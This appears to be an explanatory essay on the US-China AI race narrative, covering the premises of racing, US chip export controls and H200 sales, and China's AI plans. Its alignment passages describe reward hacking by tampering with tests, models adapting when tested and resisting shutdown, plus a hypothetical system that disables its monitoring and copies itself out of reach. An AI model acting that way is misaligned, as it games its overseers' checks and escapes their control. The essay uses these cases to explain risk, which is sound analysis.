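# The US-China AI Race as a National-Security Story, and the Claim That AI Will Serve Its Nation

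## What does it mean to call AI a race, and what does that assume?

"The AI race" is the common name for the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. People who use the phrase, most of them in the United States, usually mean more than firms competing for customers. They mean that one of the two countries will build the most powerful systems first, that the global balance of power will depend on which country does, and that the winner will be able to use what it has built.

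The American and Chinese presidents talk about AI differently. On 19 November 2026, both were in Shenzhen for a summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. Donald Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and said that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). When Xi Jinping met Trump that day, he said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to a paraphrase by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

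Some of the difference comes from genre, since an official readout is more polished than a speech. Trump also told the summit that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful managing. Still, Trump spoke of leading, which implies that the danger is falling behind, while Xi spoke of keeping control, which implies that the danger is losing it.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some definitions set the bar higher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues against racing, defines AGI as matching the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper suggests it would perhaps be as far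 ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

Much of the urgency comes from the hypothesis that AGI could lead to superintelligence by doing AI research. AI systems would help build better systems, which would then be better at the research. In a fast version of this loop, called an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one. Sceptics reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which don't speed up just because research does.

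"Superintelligence" has recently taken on a second, much looser meaning. Trump and his officials use the word, or the abbreviation "SI", for artificial intelligence in general, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains. After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House said that they had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's November readout uses "artificial intelligence". So when Trump says that "Americans invented SI", in the transcript in The Daily Jagran (2026), he means the technology that exists, not a machine far beyond human ability.

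Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or overseers intend. It is a problem because developers do not write goals directly into modern systems. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward the behaviour they want, and the system learns to produce more of whatever earned the reward. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write working code, or it may learn to make the tests pass by any means, including tampering with them. These two outcomes can look identical for a long time, because the developer sees what the model does but has little view of why. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, which makes the difference harder to find.

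Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their overseers' wishes and nobody can reliably correct or stop them, is more serious than misalignment alone. A misaligned system that an engineer can switch off is a faulty product, but a more capable system might prevent the engineer from switching it off. It would need neither malice nor consciousness to do so, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal once shut down. The likelihood of this is disputed, and Rendall and colleagues take the danger very seriously but do not call it inevitable.

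### AI as a matter of national security

A national-security framing presents AI mainly as a contest between states on which a nation's safety depends. Issues gain this status through what scholars of international relations call securitisation, in which leaders present something as a threat to survival and so justify measures they could not otherwise defend. For example, a government that regards computer chips as ordinary goods has little reason to stop its companies from selling them abroad, but export controls seem prudent once it regards chips as the means by which a rival may overtake it.

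He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications on the idea of an "AI cold war", along with major policy documents. They trace the phrase to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. They observe that "AI race" and "AI competition" can describe a fairly ordinary rivalry, whereas people who say "arms race" or "cold war" cast the other state as a threat big enough to require exceptional measures. "Cold war" also brings in military imagery and invites comparisons between China and the Soviet Union.

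Securitisation describes how people handle an issue. The threat can still be real, and people are sometimes right to treat it as a matter of security. The literature that He and Heeks survey includes some respectable reasons for treating AI this way. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder than a missile to confine to one place, and states and defence contractors are spending heavily on military AI. Critics in the same literature answer that the narrative exaggerates China's capabilities and benefits technology firms that want less regulation. They recall the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", two supposed Soviet leads over the United States that turned out not to exist. Some of these critics accept that the people raising the alarm are sincere.

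Calling AI a race changes how domestic disagreement looks. On 14 September 2026, two days after the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for slower development, Trump published a post that Townhall reprinted in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026). He alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". On that view, a person who objects to a data centre or wants more safety testing is helping China.

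### Three things "race" can mean

The word covers at least three different situations, and it matters a good deal which one a speaker has in mind.

Commercial competition is the mildest kind of race. Companies, and the countries that host them, compete for customers, engineers and influence over technical standards. There is no finish line, and the runner-up can do very well. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is partly about this kind of competition. It states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (quoted by the advisory firm American Global Strategies, 2026), though the same sentence also promises economic and military benefits.

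In an arms race, each state builds up its forces because the other does. The race can go on for decades without a winner, and both sides may end up poorer and less safe than if both had held back. AI is an awkward weapon for such a contest because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win.

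A race can also mean a contest with a finish line, in which the first to reach some level of capability wins something lasting and everyone else loses it. Trump's remark in July 2026 has this form: "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026). He did not say in that sentence where the finish line is. Writers who do specify one usually put it at AGI or superintelligence, and they rely on something like the intelligence explosion to explain why second place would be worth so little. American Global Strategies calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint". A marathon also has a finish line, but the firm means that the effort must last, which sounds more like a long competition.

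In practice, these kinds of competition differ in how much a delay matters. A company that spends three months on extra safety tests loses some sales. A state in an arms race loses some relative strength, which it may later recover. But if the race has a finish line and it is close, a three-month delay could mean losing for good, so hardly any precaution seems worth the time.

The different meanings of "race" are easy to confuse. In the same report, Asia Times described a surge of competitive models from Chinese firms such as DeepSeek. That is good evidence of commercial competition, but it does not show whether the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence before anyone else.

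### The race argument, premise by premise

People seldom set out the argument for racing in full. Its conclusion is that a country should get to the most advanced AI before its rival and should not slow down for safety on the way. To reach that conclusion, one has to grant five things:

1. Whoever builds the most advanced AI first gains a decisive advantage.
2. The rival is running the same race.
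3. A state can direct the AI built on its soil toward the national interest.
4. The AI will do what it is told.
5. Slowing down for safety costs more than it saves.

A decisive advantage, called a decisive strategic advantage in the literature, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. We can call premises 3 and 4 together the national-interest claim, the assumption that an AI system built in a country will serve that country's interests. The two are easy to confuse, but premise 3 is about how a government relates to the company that owns the model, and premise 4 is about how people relate to the model itself. Premise 3 could be false even if the model were perfectly obedient, because the model might obey the company, and the company might want something different from what the government wants.

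An imaginary case shows why the argument needs premise 4. Country A beats country B by six months to building a system that can break into almost any computer network. The lead is decisive, and the company that built the system willingly hands it to A's government, which orders it to protect A's networks and be ready to attack B's. But training rewarded the system for scoring well on security tests, and it learned to pursue the score itself. Once deployed, it disables the monitoring that might lower its score and copies itself to machines where nobody can interfere. A has won the race by every measure proposed beforehand, and the system's capabilities are real, but A does not control them, and losing the race has not made B any safer.

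The other premises are just as necessary. If the first to arrive gains no decisive advantage, A has hurried only to be ahead for a few months, until B catches up. If B is not racing, A can take its time, and rushing may even persuade B to start. If A's government cannot direct the company, the company has won rather than A, and A's citizens must hope that its interests resemble theirs. And if caution prevents more harm than it causes, A should be cautious even if everything else in the argument is true.

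Some invented numbers show how the premises can conflict. If A is careful, it has a 50% chance of finishing first, and its system would then obey with a probability of 90%. Its chance of finishing first with an obedient system is therefore 45%. If A rushes, its chance of finishing first rises to 80%, but the probability of obedience drops to 60%. Its chance of achieving both is then 48%, only three points higher, although its chance of finishing first rose by thirty. If rushing pushed the probability of obedience below about 56%, A would do better to be careful. This calculation leaves out the harm that a disobedient system might do and the harm that B might do with an obedient one, so someone who fears B's victory more than a disobedient system will weigh the same figures differently.

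In a more careful version of the argument, the leader could give up some of its lead to work on alignment when the dangerous stage arrives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. On this version, premise 5 is true for now but stops being true near the end, so supporters need to believe that the leader will recognise when that stage has arrived and be willing to slow down.

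Political speeches on AI usually focus mostly on the second premise, that a rival exists and is moving fast, and that the speaker's country must stay in front. The first premise tends to appear as a slogan, such as Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", from September 2026. On the same occasion he touched on the fifth premise by saying that winning would help to address the risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

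The third and fourth assumptions are mostly left unstated. Trump came close to stating the third in his post of 14 September, when he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". But being able to punish a company does not by itself let a government decide what the company's model will pursue. As for the fourth, Rediff reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That rule limits how much governments delegate, and it protects them only if the system stays within the limits they set.

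## How do American leaders describe the race, and what would count as winning?

American officials from both parties have described AI as a race with China since about 2017. They have never settled what the United States must do to win, and their policy on chips has repeatedly changed direction as a result. In January 2026 the Trump administration began considering licences to sell a powerful Nvidia chip to Chinese companies. In November it issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of such chips in foreign data centres without US permission. Officials defended both decisions on national security grounds.

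### From China's 2017 plan to the AI Action Plan

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation AI Development Plan, with targets of major breakthroughs by 2025 and global leadership by 2030. According to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, official Chinese talk of "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between companies and the armed forces, added to the unease in Washington. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon declared in a sponsored magazine article that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Dean Garfield, who then ran a trade association of large technology companies, called the mood in Washington "hysteria".

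Early warnings about competition from China came with no agreed policy, and people used them to argue for what they already wanted. When Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook appeared before the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean that "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A year later the Defense Secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions to argue for closer ties between government and industry, asking technology companies to work with the military.

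In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that the United States was not ready and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and many of its members came from industry. The commission judged American efforts too small in comparison with China's. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment. Most of these requests would have brought the industry money or customers, but the export controls would have cost American equipment makers some sales.

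The Biden administration took up the idea of export controls and went further. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools, according to the background to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The controls included tools because a ban on buying chips alone would have pushed China to build its own factories with American equipment. The Bureau later described the target as chips "critical for military advantage".

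Some officials also supported the controls because they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, according to Transformer, which names Jason Matheny among the people behind the controls. Matheny had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford before he worked for Schmidt's commission. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more people in the administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly. By January 2025 Axios reporters were writing that "every background conversation we had with President Biden's high command came back to China". In his farewell address that month, Biden warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats, and insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him.

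The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, named AGI as the goal of the race in its 2024 report. The report, which Rendall and colleagues quote, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret and under government direction, because American leaders feared that Germany would get one first. The comparison casts AGI as a weapon and China as the enemy who may be close to having it. It is also awkward for those who use it, because Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb.

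The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and its first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The interviewee in *The digital race*, published by the Chinese business school CKGSB, also points to the plan's description of that dominance as "unquestioned and unchallenged". The administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage states from making their own AI rules, speed up data centre construction and have government agencies, above all the Pentagon, buy AI faster. It also wanted other countries to adopt American technology. China appears in the plan mainly as a rival supplier, and the goal is to win the world market, whereas the commission had a secret weapons programme in mind eight months earlier.

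Trump's statements in 2026 do not settle which of these prizes he means. His September slogan that whoever wins AI wins implies that the race ends, but he also said that month that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", which describes a contest with no end. A News reported that at the APEC summit in November he rejected "anything to control or stifle SI" and called the technology the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution. He also used the speech to promote American gas exports and the return of American oil companies to Venezuela. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is a better fit for an industry that the United States wants to dominate than for a weapon it needs to complete first. But his objection to international rules does rest on the race, because he has repeatedly warned that they could hold the United States back against China,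 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

Members of Congress are no more precise. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". A House Republican has spoken of "an arms race". An article summarised by BISA, the British International Studies Association, describes the American story as one of winning "or at least not losing" the race. Not losing would be much easier than winning.

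### Three definitions of winning

If winning means reaching AGI first, restricting chips is the obvious way to slow China, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips and China has fewer of them than the United States. A government that holds this view should sell China as few chips as it can and close indirect routes such as smuggling and renting. Critics usually object that a ban gives Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips. But if AGI were three years away and a competitive Chinese chip industry ten, the race would end before those chips could compete. The Review Commission's recommendation fits this view, as do the calls for tighter controls by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

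David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory differently, saying that the United States will have won when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A technology stack is the layers an AI product depends on, from chips and data centres up to models and applications. On this view the United States should sell chips to China, because programmers who learn to write software for American chips tend to keep using them, and a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Sacks therefore preferred that China run its AI systems on American chips rather than make its own. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, made the same case for years, and in April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

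Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about when AGI will arrive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he is right, decades of market share matter more than delaying China by a few years, but if AGI is near, selling chips to China may let it overtake the United States. Two officials who want the same future for their country could therefore disagree about a chip sale because one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty.

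Winning can also mean military superiority. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that victory goes to the country that can "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". Having the best model gives a country little military advantage if its army takes ten years to adopt it, so under this definition military procurement and training matter more than who reaches AGI first. The matching chip policy is selective controls, with the United States denying China the chips that would strengthen its armed forces and selling it the rest.

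Chips do not divide neatly into civilian and military ones, because a processor that trains a shopping assistant can also train a system for picking targets. An official who wants to keep chips from the Chinese military can check the customers, but this works only if they are honest and do not resell. The official can instead ban all chips above a certain level of performance, but this also restricts ordinary companies. The same goal can therefore justify a near-total ban or the sale of chips a generation or two behind the best, depending on where the official sets the limit.

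### The H200 sales

The H200 is an Nvidia processor for training and running AI models. By late 2026 it was two generations behind the company's best chips, but Chinese companies still wanted it. Until December 2025, American officials by default refused applications to export it to China. After a meeting with Xi, Trump then announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the default refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips from other makers.

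Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that came with the change:

- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of the number that the seller shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
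- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

These conditions reflect all three definitions of winning. Allowing the sales makes sense if the aim is to keep China on American technology, and Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, said that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Screening buyers reflects the military concern. The cap protects an American lead in computing power by limiting a company's H200 sales to China to at most half of its sales at home. But a country that thought it was racing China to AGI would hardly supply its rival with half as many of these chips as it kept, and a country that wanted China to depend on American chips would have no reason to cap sales. The tariff raises money but serves none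 of the three aims.

Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China never became large. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to use domestic processors and restricted imports. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, but that figure covers the H200's whole chip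 family. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China.

This counts against one part of the case for selling. Sacks and Huang assumed that China would come to depend on American chips if the United States allowed it to, but the Chinese government saw the same possibility and refused. Supporters can answer that Beijing had learned from three years of American controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that Chinese companies, unlike their government, were eager to buy. Opponents have not won the argument either, because so few chips arrived that nobody found out what Chinese developers would have done with 600,000 of them.

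The newest restrictions address a gap in the older ones. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on it in, say, a Malaysian data centre, because the Bureau had advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant shift in policy. Since 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Russia, Iran or one of about twenty other places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

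The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H200s. The chips waiting in Hong Kong, which the same administration had allowed Nvidia to sell, together have about 800 times that much.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology from its adversaries. These aims conflict in the rule itself. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. These are large markets of the kind that Sacks wanted to run on American technology, and buyers there who have to wait for a licence may consider Chinese alternatives. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote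 Access* (2026) notes that the rule exempts qualifying American-owned customers in those countries, subject to reporting, so these companies can still operate the chips there without a licence.

How much the restrictions cost the United States depends partly on whether Nvidia has other customers for its chips. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because orders for the newest chips already exceed what Nvidia can supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers, and American industry loses little for now. The longer-term worry is still that Chinese chipmakers will grow while the restrictions protect them from American competition.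 China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures without naming any.

### Disagreement inside the government

In its announcement, the Bureau described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, even though the Bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. WilmerHale's lawyers take this as a sign of how divided the government was over issuing the rule at all.

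The quarrel had become public a few days earlier, on 13 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted to put Megaspeed on an export-control list. Megaspeed is a Singapore company through which Chinese firms have gained access to Nvidia's chips. Only Commerce could act; it "has the pen", Bessent said (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). He had already confronted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the White House Situation Room, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Huang had resigned from Nvidia the day before Bessent's interview, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive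 whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. Beijing denies the spying allegation. Megaspeed says it takes export law extremely seriously and that there is no evidence it shipped chips to China illegally.

Bessent also said that Trump had "made it very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". That seemed to exclude the H200, the H100's successor, even though Trump himself had announced that he would allow its sale to China. Bessent may have meant chips with more processing power than the H100. The two chips are about equal by the measure that the new rule uses, and the H200's advantage is mostly in its memory.

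In Congress, both parties attacked the administration's handling of the sales. Two leading Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, told Lutnick to preserve his records on Nvidia's exports. Republican committee chairmen in the House asked Huang and Kessler to appear, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted Lutnick to testify, by subpoena if necessary. Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to the Financial Express article *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. These critics, who do not dispute that there is a race, want to know whether the government has let China have too much.

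Senator Bernie Sanders has come closer to disputing it. In the spring of 2026, at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists, he called for international cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". By the autumn Bessent was the cabinet's leading advocate of tighter chip controls, but in this response he spoke of standards, as Sacks does.

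### Who promotes the race, and do they believe in it?

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most detailed account of how the story spread. Liu set out its argument in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The study uses documentary evidence to follow the story from the reaction to China's 2017 plan until early 2026. It compares what technology executives and investors said about China in advertisements, essays and testimony with what they wanted from the government and what they received.

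Companies invoked China to get military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Palantir and Scale AI both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. OpenAI's suggestions to the administration for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in connection with every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI race* reports that the race has similarly been invoked against antitrust and privacy rules.

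The study also helps to explain the reversals in chip policy, because different groups influenced the government at different times. Under Biden these included Schmidt and his think tank, the research organisations CSET and RAND, and Anthropic. Many of them worried about AGI and favoured restricting chip sales to China. Trump's AI advisers came largely from technology investing, and several of them, like Nvidia, preferred to allow the sales. Both groups said that the United States had to beat China. Nvidia's and Anthropic's positions also matched their business interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them.

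Motive is harder to establish than interest, because a company that cynically exaggerates the Chinese threat would publish much the same advertisements and accept the same contracts as one that sincerely fears it. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his 2024 essay on the need to beat China to AGI, and the fund invests in the chips, energy and data centres that he had said the country must build. That could be self-interest, but someone who believed the essay would invest the same way. The study's strongest evidence of bad faith concerns Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to a report in the *New Yorker*, he told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch", though this is a single official's judgement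 and reaches us at third hand.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, a lobbyist will mention China whether or not he is worried about it, and OpenAI's 30 mentions are better evidence of what officials respond to than of what the company believes. They also suggest that the demand for the story comes partly from the government, and not only from Silicon Valley.

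Liu grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and there is evidence for this. Matheny was working on threats to human survival before there was much money in AI policy. Garfield represented some of the largest technology companies and still called the alarm hysteria, which would be surprising if the whole industry had planned it. Those who fear China can also cite its government's statements about military-civil fusion and global leadership. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded CSET and RAND while they were helping to shape Biden's policy.

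Sincere people can still be mistaken, and things other than profit might mislead them. The peer-reviewed article *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the American story of an arms race draws on old racial ideas about China, which people may absorb without seeking to profit. Even if the fear is sincere, its accuracy depends on what the Chinese government is trying to do with AI.

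## How do Chinese leaders describe AI, and is China racing to superintelligence?

China's published plans for AI set targets for industrial output, adoption and technological independence. They set no deadline for superintelligence, and the current Five-Year Plan has only half a sentence on AGI, which may not be the right translation of the Chinese term. This casts doubt on the second premise of the race argument, that China is racing toward the same goal. But some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI, the armed forces want AI for war, and the government does not publish everything it does.

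### Targets and deadlines

The State Council's 2017 AI plan, which alarmed Washington, set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020, China's AI industry was to draw level with its competitors, according to the summary in OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. The core AI industry was to be worth 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*. The 2030 target was 1 trillion yuan, with related industries worth 10 trillion, according to the OECD. In July 2026 Xi said that the core industries of China's "smart economy" were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was counting the same industries, China reached its 2030 target for the core industry about four years early.

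The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* says AGI was in the plan from the start. It cites the State Council's definition of new-generation AI, which included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" in the foundation's translation. But that phrase describes a research topic, and the plan's dated targets were for output and international standing.

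In August 2025 the State Council issued instructions for an initiative called "AI+", or AI Plus, which is mostly about getting people to use AI. The State Council (2025) chose six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target is for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include AI-equipped phones, cars and wearables, so people replacing their phones as usual can account for some of the increase. Officials are also to encourage the use of AI in crop breeding, elder care and housekeeping.

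An opinion article in the South China Morning Post noted that the directive "stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence", but also said its ambitions go well beyond everyday applications. The State Council asked for new model architectures, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which a country would need to build frontier models.

The most authoritative plan is the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature adopted on 12 March 2026. It is the first such plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the American chip controls, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out. Judging by EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners are focused mainly on adoption. They want AI to help regulate power systems, assist teachers, support diagnosis in local clinics and keep people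 company. They also want China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI in a passage on algorithms. It encourages work on agents, robots and swarms of cooperating machines, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese original, quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It interprets "explore" as a hedge, since Beijing may not be convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route to more general AI, and may not want to tie its strategy to a contested concept. The forum post explains the brevity more harshly, saying that the planners probably don't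 understand what AGI would mean. On either explanation, the planners are not racing to build AGI.

In one firmer line, the planners intend to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". But the line appears under brain science in a list of frontier science projects, at the end of an entry about neural activity and treating brain diseases.

The planners use much stronger language about chips. They promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, along with machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. This amounts to a crash programme to end China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

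### General AI or general-purpose AI?

The Chinese term in these plans is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "for general use", so the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. English speakers distinguish the two. General-purpose AI only has to be useful for many different tasks, so a chatbot that drafts letters, translates them and fixes computer code already qualifies.

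One commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* therefore prefers "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and adds that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replies that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans set the government's top-level priorities. An essay from High Capacity, Kyle Chan's newsletter on Chinese technology, has evidence for both readings. The copy on Personal Learnings quotes a Chinese text that equates the term with "strong AI" that can generalise as people do and draw on experience to solve new problems, which sounds like AGI. But the essay also finds that Beijing's city government used the term in 2023 in a way that sounds more like "general AI".

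The ambiguity is a problem for both sides of the debate. If the phrase meant AGI in 2017, the 2026 plan was not the first explicit reference to it, but if it meant general-purpose models then, it may still mean that now. Some of the 2026 plan's drafters must have known what AGI means in English, and they may have found it convenient to use a phrase that commits them to so little. Even if it does mean AGI, the sentence includes no deadline or budget, puts nobody in charge, and doesn't mention superintelligence.

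### Xi on control, openness and security

Xi's speeches on AI are mostly about who controls it and who benefits. On 17 July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?", according to Xinhua's *Full text* of his speech (2026). He offered four principles, none of which involves reaching a level of capability before anyone else. Countries should share technology and encourage open source, in which developers publish their models for others to use and modify; keep AI "always under human control"; protect the diversity of cultures; and agree on common rules, with an important role for the United Nations.

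At the APEC summit in November, where Trump claimed the lead in superintelligence, Xi said only a few sentences about AI in his remarks to the other leaders. He called AI and the digital economy an engine of growth and wanted to "encourage the broad application of AI". He did not mention AGI. A day earlier he had told business leaders that China was a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for frontier technologies, and his examples were robots in factories and on farms, self-driving cars and delivery drones.

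This language is gentler than Trump's, but it also serves national power. In November 2025 Xi was still proposing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. By July 2026 it existed in Shanghai, and he was offering developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. He also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather-warning system. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, which The Daily Jagran describes as an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems. Engineers who learn on Chinese models are likely to keep using them. David Sacks made the same argument for selling American chips.

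Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but the US government justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. His own government also uses the concept freely. Its AI Plus instructions include applying AI to "maintaining and shaping national security", and its Five-Year Plan opens with warnings about "hegemony and power politics" and a call to take the initiative in "fierce international competition".

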